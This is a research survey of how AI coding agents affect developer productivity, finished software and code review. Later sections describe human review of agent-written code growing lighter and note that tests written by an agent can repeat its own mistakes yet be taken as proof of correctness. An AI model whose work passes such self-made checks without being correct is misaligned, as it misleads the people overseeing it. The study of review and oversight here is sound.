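Ines did 26 hours' worth of work in eight, so AI made her more than three times as fast. But without AI she would have fixed her four bugs and gone home. She would never have built the dashboard, because it would have taken 18 hours, in which she could have fixed nine bugs. AI therefore raised the value of her day from 4 to 5.5, a factor of about 1.4. Both figures are correct, and they are close to what the median respondent reported for speed and for one of the value questions.

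METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) turns this into a general rule. The speedup on old tasks is how much faster a person with AI can do the work they would have done without it. For Ines it is 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.33. The speedup on new tasks is how much longer the work they now choose would have taken by hand, which for Ines is 26 ÷ 8, or 3.25. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two:

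speedup on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speedup on new tasks

The gain in value is at least as large as the first figure because people can shift their time toward work that takes less time with AI. It is no larger than the second because that figure includes every hour of avoided work, even when the work wasn't worth that much time.

The gap between the two speedups depends on how unevenly AI helps. In METR's example, a developer spends half the day writing documents and half writing pull requests. If AI makes pull requests twice as fast and leaves documents unchanged, the two speedups are 1.33 and 1.5, close enough that either is a rough estimate of the gain in value. If AI makes pull requests five times as fast, the speedups are 1.67 and 3, and the gain in value is about 2.24.

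The rule assumes that people divide their time to produce the most value, and that they know how much AI speeds up each task. METR's first trial shows that people can badly misjudge the speedup. If Ines had misjudged it for the dashboard and spent four hours on that task, her day could have produced less value than if she had used AI only to fix bugs.

METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick, and that add little value for the time they seem to save. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives an example from one author's experience. He began building personal apps with Claude Code once it could produce a working app from a single request. Apps that would once have taken months now took minutes, which felt like a huge gain in productivity. But he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they had never been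 worth much to him. In cases like this, the speedup on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any amount.

Even a real gain in value to one person may not reach the company's finished product. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) finds that gains in coding only partly carry through to it.

### How far to trust the large numbers

Low-value tasks can explain why people in the survey reported more speed than value, but METR gives several reasons to doubt the accuracy of both answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because their work was different or because they remembered that the developers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points.

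METR also examined seven people who said on two or more questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could inspect public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Respondents' answers were fairly consistent with one another, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

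Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was under way then, and its developers believed they were faster with AI when they were slower. The survey and the trial had different participants and questions, so the trial can't show that the survey answers are wrong, but it does show that people who are losing time can give an estimate that large.

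Researchers can use transcripts to estimate speed without relying on people's memories. In METR's *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (February 2026), Amy Deng studied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff, all produced in January 2026. She used a language model to estimate, from a summary of each session, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. She compared this with the time each person had spent, measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 times as fast for one person to 13 times as fast for another.

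Deng treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. The model was checked against only 34 human estimates, and it usually gave a longer time than the person did. People use Claude Code on tasks where they expect it to help, so the transcripts leave out work where it wouldn't. Someone who is four times as fast during four hours of coding and gains nothing in four hours of meetings is 2.5 times as fast over the day. The time count may also miss work, such as half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing a message.

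The transcripts also included Cadillac tasks, work that would not have been done without AI. One staff member looked back at eight pull requests and judged that three and a half of them would not have existed without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. In Anthropic's staff survey, respondents reported that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise.

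The person with the highest figure also ran the most agents in parallel, averaging more than two main agents at once. The others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng suggests that trials in which people do one task at a time may miss some of the gain from working in parallel. But the extra tasks people run in parallel may also be less valuable, and seven people are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

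Estimates for chat assistants have a similar weakness. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude's chatbot could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They calculated this from the share of work tasks for which people regularly used Claude (about 11%, weighted by wages) and the reduction in time on those tasks (80%). METR thinks the result is probably too high, because the savings come from requests that people chose to give to Claude. A translator may save 80% of the time on a paragraph they paste into the chat, but much less on a legal document they prefer to translate themselves, although both belong to the same category of task.

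### Newer models and mixed results

METR's November 2026 pilot avoids these selection problems by comparing two Anthropic models on one fixed task. Participants had less reason to refuse to take part because none had to work without AI, and they couldn't withhold a favorite task because the task was fixed. The pilot doesn't include a comparison with unaided work, which is becoming harder to make as fewer developers are willing to go without AI.

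Two other results from 2026 suggest large gains among people who build AI, though neither measures the time spent on a task. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa used that figure and standard economic assumptions to argue that coding agents alone were making Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate is much lower than the eightfold rise in code and depends on how well the assumptions describe the researchers' work.

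The other is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how quickly the company's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Depending on the analysis, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. The published version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it removed, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

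Results like these are hard to combine, even when they all seem to measure time. Measures of time were the most common type among the 187 measures in the review by Wittig and colleagues. But some studies timed people directly, while others asked them how much time they thought they had saved. Some timed a whole task and others only part of one. Wittig and colleagues concluded that even closely related results can usually show only whether people became faster or slower when compared, not by how much.

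In the review, less experienced developers seem to save more time, and the benefit tends to shrink as tasks become more complex. Findings on senior developers conflict. Some studies find smaller gains, some find losses, and one finds that only experienced developers benefit. Few studies are detailed enough to explain these differences. Wittig and colleagues counted 44 factors that researchers had discussed as possible influences on their results, such as experience with AI tools or the size of the project. Of these, 21 appeared in a single paper, a study of real tasks in which AI made developers slower.

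## Whether faster coding becomes more finished software

When a developer writes the code for a feature in half the usual time, someone still has to decide what the feature should do, review the code, test it and release it. If AI speeds up only the coding, the effect on finished software depends on how much of the total work was coding before AI.

### Why a gain in one step shrinks

Suppose that coding takes up a share *p* of the total working time, and that AI makes coding *s* times as fast while every other step takes as long as before. Output is then multiplied by:

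1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new working time per feature as a fraction of the old time. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical team that needs 100 hours for a feature: 30 for coding, 20 for review, and 50 for everything else, such as planning, meetings and release.

| | Coding | Review | Everything else | Total hours | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | – |
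| Coding twice as fast | 15 | 20 | 50 | 85 | +18% |
| Coding twice as fast, review takes 49% longer | 15 | 30 | 50 | 95 | +5% |
| Coding takes no time at all | 0 | 20 | 50 | 70 | +43% |

Doubling the speed of coding saves 15 hours per feature, so the same team can finish about 18% more features. If review takes 49% longer, it uses up nearly ten of those hours, and if it takes 75% longer, it uses up all of them. Even if coding took no time, this team's output would rise by less than 50%.

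The shares are illustrative. The 49% is a real estimate from the August 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's study, but it measures elapsed time, including hours when nobody is working on the pull request. The extra work for reviewers may therefore be smaller or larger than 49%.

The formula also assumes that people can spend the hours they save on whichever step needs them. A developer who finishes coding early can't always review a colleague's change, because a good review takes some knowledge of the surrounding code. If only a few people have that knowledge, faster coding mostly lengthens their review queue, and the team gains less than the formula predicts. The team gains more if AI also speeds up the other steps, for example by drafting plans or writing tests.

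### More code at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, followed code through these steps at 718 firms. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers see what their engineering teams are doing. The August version covers about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries, and updates in Jira, a task-tracking program.

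The economists used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted the tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption had little to do with how fast a firm was growing, because it often depended on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took. But a firm that rushes to adopt agents might also be changing other things about how it works.

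Adopting code completion and chat assistants increased firms' output of lines of code by 12%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were significant.

Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant increase in finished work after firms adopted agents. They counted resolved Jira issues (tasks or bugs that a team closes once the code is in use) and completed "epics" (whole features or projects). Both rose slightly, and the economists could rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. Even with a 12% rise, only 40% of the gain in lines of code would have passed through to finished work.

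Some people at a firm don't use the tools it buys, so all of these estimates are probably lower than the effect on an active user. Non-users should lower the estimates for both code and finished work, though, so they can't easily explain the gap between the two. Teams may also have taken on bigger tasks, so that each resolved issue represented more work. Chen and Stratton tested this by training a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

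A preliminary version of the study, released in January 2026, also found no significant increase in features shipped, and Jellyfish suggested other reasons for that result at the time. Developers may spend the time they save on testing or on cleaning up old code, which improves the software without adding features. Some companies also keep AI away from their most important projects and use it on bug backlogs and maintenance. Either way, the count of finished features would miss some of the benefit.

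Firms could also have used the gain to produce the same software with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no sign of this. Using LinkedIn profiles, they ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment. Their estimate for engineers alone is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a moderate reduction in engineering jobs remains possible.

### The queue for review

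Chen and Stratton attribute much of the lost gain to code review. After firms adopted agents, the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%. The share of pull requests where reviewers requested changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. Ars Technica reported these results in October 2026, in a story quoted in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026).

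Reviewers therefore had more work. With 23% more pull requests and 35% more comments on each, the total number of comments would rise by about two-thirds, but the share of workers who reviewed code rose by only 14%. AI reviewers wrote 23.3% of review comments, and 80% of the firms used them in some form by March 2026.

More requests for changes could mean that agents write worse code, or that reviewers examine code more critically when an agent wrote it. Either way, extra work for colleagues and developers' own revisions seem to have offset much of the time developers saved writing code.

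Chen and Stratton revised their paper on November 14, 2026. The new results use data up to August 2026 and now cover 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff's summary in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The page for a German podcast episode, Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), gives the same sample figures.

| Change after firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
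|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise; at most 12% | +14%, borderline significant |
| Time in review | +49% (until merge) | +56% (until approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the limit that the August version set. The extra five months of data cover newer agents and firms that had more time to learn to use them, but the set of firms also changed, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is real progress. Firms finish somewhat more software, and about 38% of the gain in pull requests passes through to resolved issues. The claim that agents produce more code but no more software, which many people repeated in October, is now out of date.

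In the November version, Chen and Stratton also estimate that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7%, while labor on review rose by 43.4%. With those changes, the invented team that spent 30 hours on coding and 20 on review would spend about seven fewer hours coding and about nine more reviewing.

This would be hard to fix by asking more people to review. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the data. A firm can hire another engineer in a month or two, but that person may need much longer to learn a large system well enough to catch mistakes in it.

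Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to the large increase in code by approving it without much thought. He changed his mind after reading in the new version that review at these firms had become slower and more demanding, and that the number of bug reports per developer had not changed significantly. He cautions that companies that pay for a service like Jellyfish are probably better organized than most, and that bug reports are a poor measure of serious failures, which the data don't cover.

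### From code to releases and users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a much steeper decline among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many of the adopters' contemporaries who seemed not to use AI may have been using it privately.

| Change after adoption | Code completion | Agents working alongside the developer |
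|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Pull requests | – | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

A 741% increase means more than eight times as many lines. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since an agent can produce thousands of lines where a person would have written fewer or none. The gap between pull requests and releases is more informative, but a release can contain any number of changes. A developer who publishes a new version every month and puts twice as much into each one would show no increase in releases.

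Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the economists didn't estimate releases for agents that work alone on a remote computer, because those agents can't release software directly.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. The economists estimate it at 0.25, which means that code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. If the two inputs are equally important, their relationship at this elasticity is:

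output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative. At this elasticity, no amount of extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the later stages, whatever the weights.

The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store, the Chrome Web Store and, to a lesser extent, Google Play, but has changed little on SourceForge. The economists found that total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Neither explanation is very informative about software that companies write for their own staff or for business customers, which these marketplaces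 mostly leave out.

O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a similar pattern in 28 million automated workflows run by CircleCI, which builds and tests code for software teams. Activity was high on the separate branches where developers prepare changes, but throughput on the main branch, which holds the accepted code, was flat or falling.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure would be merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

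The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes months when an engineer produced none, increased 2.31-fold.

These ratios include everything that changed at the company over the period, not just AI. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues used logs from Cursor and Claude Code to find when each developer started using either tool. They again used difference-in-differences, this time comparing each developer with colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Throughput rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept growing as the developer used it more. By April 2026, these two effects together had raised throughput to 1.46 times its original level, which the researchers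 take as their main, cautious estimate.

Most of that 1.46 comes from the part of the gain that grows with use, which is harder to interpret. Developers who get more done also accumulate more AI-written code, so heavy use may partly result from high output. Two alternative methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods miss some of the gain because they attribute all of the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to general changes over time. The comparison group had also used some AI. Of the 113 developers recorded in the logs as never adopting it, 36 had written at least one pull request that the company labeled as AI-authored. AI very probably raised throughput, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

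A public target gives people a reason to raise the number without doing more work. The researchers tested for several ways this could have happened.

| If this explained the rise | One would expect | He and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from the announcement | A jump for everyone soon after June 2025 | A rise of about 10% tied to that date |
| Splitting work into small pieces | Smaller pull requests | The median grew from 35 to 61 lines |
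| Padding with routine changes | Mostly maintenance work | Features grew 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests |
| Longer hours | Many more working days | A rise from 14.1 to 15.2 active days a month, at most a fifth of the gain |

The results make simple gaming unlikely, but they don't show how much the extra work was worth. Pull requests contained more lines but changed about the same number of files, which may only mean that AI writes longer code. The researchers sorted pull requests mainly by title and could not classify a third of them. They also couldn't tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

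The gain was much larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised throughput by 44% in repositories (separate collections of code) created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only cause. Still, the difference fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers working on large, mature projects. Seniority mattered less. Junior, senior and staff engineers gained between 27% and 42%, without significant differences, while managers, many of whom had written little code before, gained 86%.

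The company had close to ideal conditions for AI to succeed, with many new repositories and no limit on what developers could spend on the tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, or from less than $2 to about $19 per pull request. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect.

### What happened to review at that company

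Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. They grew faster than pull requests per developer because more developers were active. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

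Percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. The table converts them into numbers, starting from 100 pull requests before the target.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
| With silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| Without a substantive human review (the two rows above combined) | 61 | 245 |

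People at the company commented on 65 pull requests, up from 39. But the number that nobody commented on quadrupled, and the number that no colleague reviewed rose ninefold. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it, but a pull request with no human review has been checked at most by its author and an automated reviewer.

He and colleagues looked for signs that worse code was being merged. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. After merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week. But they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature there, so the extra bug fixes seem to reflect more activity overall rather than more bugs.

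This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that quality held up, because a team reverts a change only if someone notices a problem and undoing the change is easier than fixing it. If the code slowly became less reliable or harder to change, these figures wouldn't show it for some time.

After the target was announced, AI-authored pull requests that people reviewed received 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. They went through no more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from reviewers needing more time, not from extra work by the authors. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because developers may give agents changes that are more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

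### How both results can be right

Chen and Stratton found that firms finished only slightly more work, while He and colleagues found that pull requests per developer doubled at one company. The results differ partly because the two studies counted different things. He and colleagues had no access to the company's task tracker, so they don't know how many more tasks it finished. If 38% of its gain in pull requests carried through to finished tasks, as in the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, the cautious estimate of a 46% increase in pull requests would mean about 18% more finished tasks. That is close to the 14% average across the 655 firms.

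The two studies also differ in how much the developers used AI. Chen and Stratton measured the average effect of a firm adopting agents, whether its engineers used them every day or hardly at all. He et al. followed individual developers, many of whom used AI heavily and had at least nine months of practice. These developers' throughput was about 1.5 times its earlier level three months after they started, and twice the earlier level after nine months.

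Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) also link larger gains to heavier use in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*. They followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025 and compared each engineer's weeks with one another. In the weeks when engineers used Copilot most, they completed 40.5% more pull requests than in weeks when they didn't use it, with similar amounts of time spent coding and browsing the web. Moderate use went with a 39% increase. Their teammates' output hardly changed in those weeks, which makes a team-wide deadline an unlikely explanation. The increase was largest for pull requests that touched seven or more files, so engineers weren't just splitting up their work. But they may have used Copilot most in weeks when their tasks happened to suit it, and Heilman and colleagues work for the company that sells the tool. Like He and colleagues, they counted pull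 requests, not finished features.

The firms also handled the pressure on review differently. In Chen and Stratton's sample, people still did most of the reviewing, and pull requests waited longer. At the company with the target, automated reviewers wrote about half of all comments, and nearly a third of pull requests received no human review. Merging changes without human review is one way to turn more code into more merged pull requests, which helps explain why that company's numbers rose so much more.

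Firms have a strong incentive to speed up review. Woodruff describes a simulation from the November version in which software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review keeps improving at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341%. Projections that far ahead depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but they give managers a reason to see reviewers as the obstacle.

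A firm can speed up review by keeping changes small and testing them better, or by requiring less review. Woodruff points out that both reduce the time to approval, so a manager who watches only that number can't tell which the firm did. At the company with the target, 90% of merged pull requests took less than about 66 hours from first commit to merge at the worst point in 2025, and that figure later fell. For pull requests with a substantive human review, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rush began. The overall wait fell because fewer changes received a substantive review.

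## Whether reviewers still inspect the code

At the company that doubled its pull requests, He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. Researchers need better signs of attention than an approval to learn whether people still inspect code that an agent wrote.

### Signs of an engaged review

An engaged reviewer reads the change, works out what it does, and compares that with what it should do, but only some of this work leaves a record.

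| Sign | Why it suggests engagement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | The reviewer found something to discuss | Good code gives a careful reader little to write about |
| Questions | The reviewer is trying to understand the change | A reviewer who knows the code well may have none |
| Requested changes | The reviewer held the code to a standard | The request may concern only a name or the layout |
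| Gaze | The reviewer's eyes rested on the code | People also stare at code that confuses them |
| Defects caught | The review prevented a problem | The number means little unless one knows how many defects were there |

Review comments are easy to count, but most have little to do with bugs. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which only 15% of the changes from code review affected how the program worked. The rest improved its structure or documentation. A fall in comments could therefore mean that reviewers stopped commenting on naming but still caught as many bugs as before.

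Reviewers can also appear to inspect code without reading much of it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct, although tests written by the same agent can repeat the mistakes in its code.

The number of defects reviewers catch would be the best measure of whether they still inspect the code. To use it, researchers have to plant defects or wait to see which ones turn up later, and few studies of AI-written code have done either.

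### Automation complacency

The worry about reviewers comes from research on pilots. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system detected malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. When monitoring was their only task, participants did it very well whether or not the reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later experiments, concludes that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's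 attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

A developer who reviews an agent's pull requests between stretches of their own work is in a similar position to the people who had to steer, but a pull request stays on the screen until someone deals with it, while a warning light may come and go. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that most definitions of complacency require a person to monitor an automated system, check it less often than they should, and miss failures as a result. Falling comment counts are at best evidence of less checking, and can't establish that reviewers checked too little or that bugs got through.

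### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that individual reviewers became complacent over time. It used AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests written by coding agents. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced the dataset with more than 456,000 pull requests. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

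A review in the dataset is an approval, a request for changes, or a set of comments with no verdict. Yu and colleagues compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments with no verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
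| Words of such comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Comparing the two extremes makes the change look large. When Yu and colleagues instead compared the early and late halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The halves are also more reliable for judging individuals, because the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so a tenth is just one or two. Between the two halves, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

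The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. Those hours include nights, weekends and time in a queue, so a reviewer who takes longer to respond may still spend less time reading.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code is usually sound, and adjusted their trust to match. A growing backlog may have slowed them down and eventually made them more inclined to let changes through. Or, after many good experiences, they may have started approving changes out of habit.

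Yu and colleagues favor habituation, probably made worse by workload, as the explanation for reviewers approving more and commenting less. They argue that if reviewers had only gained well-founded trust, they would approve more but inspect as deeply as ever. Instead, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Those whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely moved wrote about as much as before.

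This argument treats comments as a measure of inspection, but they mainly record what the reviewer found. Suppose a reviewer reads every line of 20 pull requests and finds 20 problems. The company behind the agent then releases a better version, and the reviewer reads the next 20 pull requests just as closely but finds only ten problems. The reviewer will approve more and comment less, as in the data. All four agents that Yu and colleagues examined most closely received updates during 2025. The researchers checked that the pull requests hadn't become smaller, but they had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

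They also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time. In a statistical model of each person's reviews, approval rose with the number of reviews done and hardly at all with the date. That would be evidence against better agents causing the rise, since an update reaches experienced and new reviewers on the same day. But each person's review count also rises over time, so the two effects are hard to tell apart with 17 reviews.

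Experience could also improve the code itself. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study in which Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 by who had reviewed them and who had added code to them. Usually one developer did all the reviewing and fixing, and nobody else on the project saw the code. That developer may often be the one who instructed the agent. If so, approvals could rise because people learn which tasks to give the agent and how to describe them. Many reviews of agent code would also be more like an author checking a draft than a colleague checking it independently.

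### Two control groups with different answers

In October 2026, a second study using AIDev reached a different conclusion. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as automation complacency would predict. But the reviews of 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity changed in the same ways, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development, not to agents.

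As a control group, Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of 6,618 pull requests that people had written in the same repositories. Of the reviewers, 728 had reviewed both human and agent pull requests. In January 2025, reviewers approved agent code 30.7% of the time and human code 37.8% of the time. By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, while approval of agent code had risen to about ten percentage points above that.

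The two designs are suited to different questions. Yu and colleagues compared code by agents and by people within the same projects, so they could test whether reviewers were becoming more lenient with everyone, and found that they weren't. But the comparison can't show why approval of agent code rose relative to human code, since better agent code and more lenient review of it would both have this effect. The human code used for comparison may also have changed. If developers give the easy jobs to agents and keep the hard ones, approval of human code can fall even if nobody changes how they review.

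Awan's design can show whether reviewing also became lighter in repositories without agents, which Yu and colleagues could not test because every project in their data had agents. However, an agent is easy to detect when it opens a pull request under its own account, but if a developer has one write code on a laptop and submits it under their own name, the pull request looks like any other human's. If the control repositories contained much code of this kind, AI could have changed reviewing in both groups, and the comparison would hide the change. With only 228 controls, the comparison could also miss a modest effect of agents.

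Reviewers in Awan's control group became more permissive toward code in projects without agents, while in Yu and colleagues' data, approval of human code fell. The studies covered different projects and measured permissiveness differently, which might explain the discrepancy. Both support the conclusion that people reviewed agent code more lightly as 2025 went on, but they aren't independent evidence for it because they take their agent pull requests from the same dataset. Awan's controls make it doubtful that working with agents was the cause, and neither study measured whether more bugs got through review.

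Two other analyses of GitHub data found light review of AI-written code, and the reason is again uncertain. *On Autopilot* (2026) reports that pull requests written with AI help received significantly less feedback than those written by people alone. More than two-thirds of the AI-assisted pull requests came from contributors who had not previously owned any of the project's code, and such contributors got faster approvals and lighter reviews than core members. Newcomers may take on smaller and safer jobs, which would make a light review reasonable, but otherwise one would expect their changes to need more checking.

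*Silent Reliance or Diligent Review* examined 212,297 agent pull requests and found that projects merged 73.9% of them without modification. People typically responded to a new pull request within about 12 minutes, compared with the 3.9 hours that Yu and colleagues measured among repeat reviewers. A quick response is to be expected from a developer who has just given an agent a task and is waiting for the result, but it would be more worrying from a colleague who had never seen the change.

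### What reviewers look at

Eye tracking measures attention more directly than comments do. Khojah and colleagues recorded where 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations looked while each reviewed four Python files, which averaged about 77 lines. Labels on some sections said that an AI tool called CodeForgeAI had generated them. The tool didn't exist, and people had written all of the code before ChatGPT or Copilot came out. Each section had the label for only some participants, so any difference in how people read it came from what they believed about its origin.

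The researchers measured fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot for more than a fifth of a second. Participants fixated longer on code with the AI label. The difference was negligible for simple sections and grew with complexity. On one six-line section, the label added about five seconds to an average of 15. On a 25-line section, it added 15 seconds, an increase of 60%.

The length of the jumps didn't change. Short jumps usually indicate line-by-line reading and long ones skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labeled code without reading it more thoroughly. Many participants had said in interviews that they did review it more thoroughly. The conclusion depends on using jump length to measure thoroughness, but longer fixation could also be a form of care. The paper cites a study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more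 of the bugs.

Khojah and colleagues planted several faults in every file but chose not to measure how many the participants found, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance. The experiment therefore shows that a label attracts attention, but not whether that attention helps people find faults.

The study also can't show whether reviewers become less careful as they see more AI-labeled code. Its participants reviewed four files in an hour with a researcher in the room, whereas Yu and colleagues followed people for up to six months.

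The interviews suggest that reviewers can spend the same amount of time on code but check different things. Twenty of the 32 participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code ("Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code," one engineer said). The other 12 changed what they looked for depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected its logic to be right, and checked whether the code was readable and followed the project's style. Those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. If everyone on a team trusts the agent, the team could spend as long on review as before and still miss more serious bugs, because its members are checking style.

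Earlier experiments with such labels had mixed results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three of them. In one, 37 students accepted machine-labeled changes slightly less often. In another, 28 students who knew that an AI had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better at repairing it. The largest tested whether 385 developers caught mistakes when deciding whether to accept correct and incorrect revisions. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. If that holds in ordinary work, the size and complexity of what agents submit may matter more than whether reviewers know that an agent wrote it.

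### What reviewers say they require

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each answered matching questions about code written by people and code written by AI.

| | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
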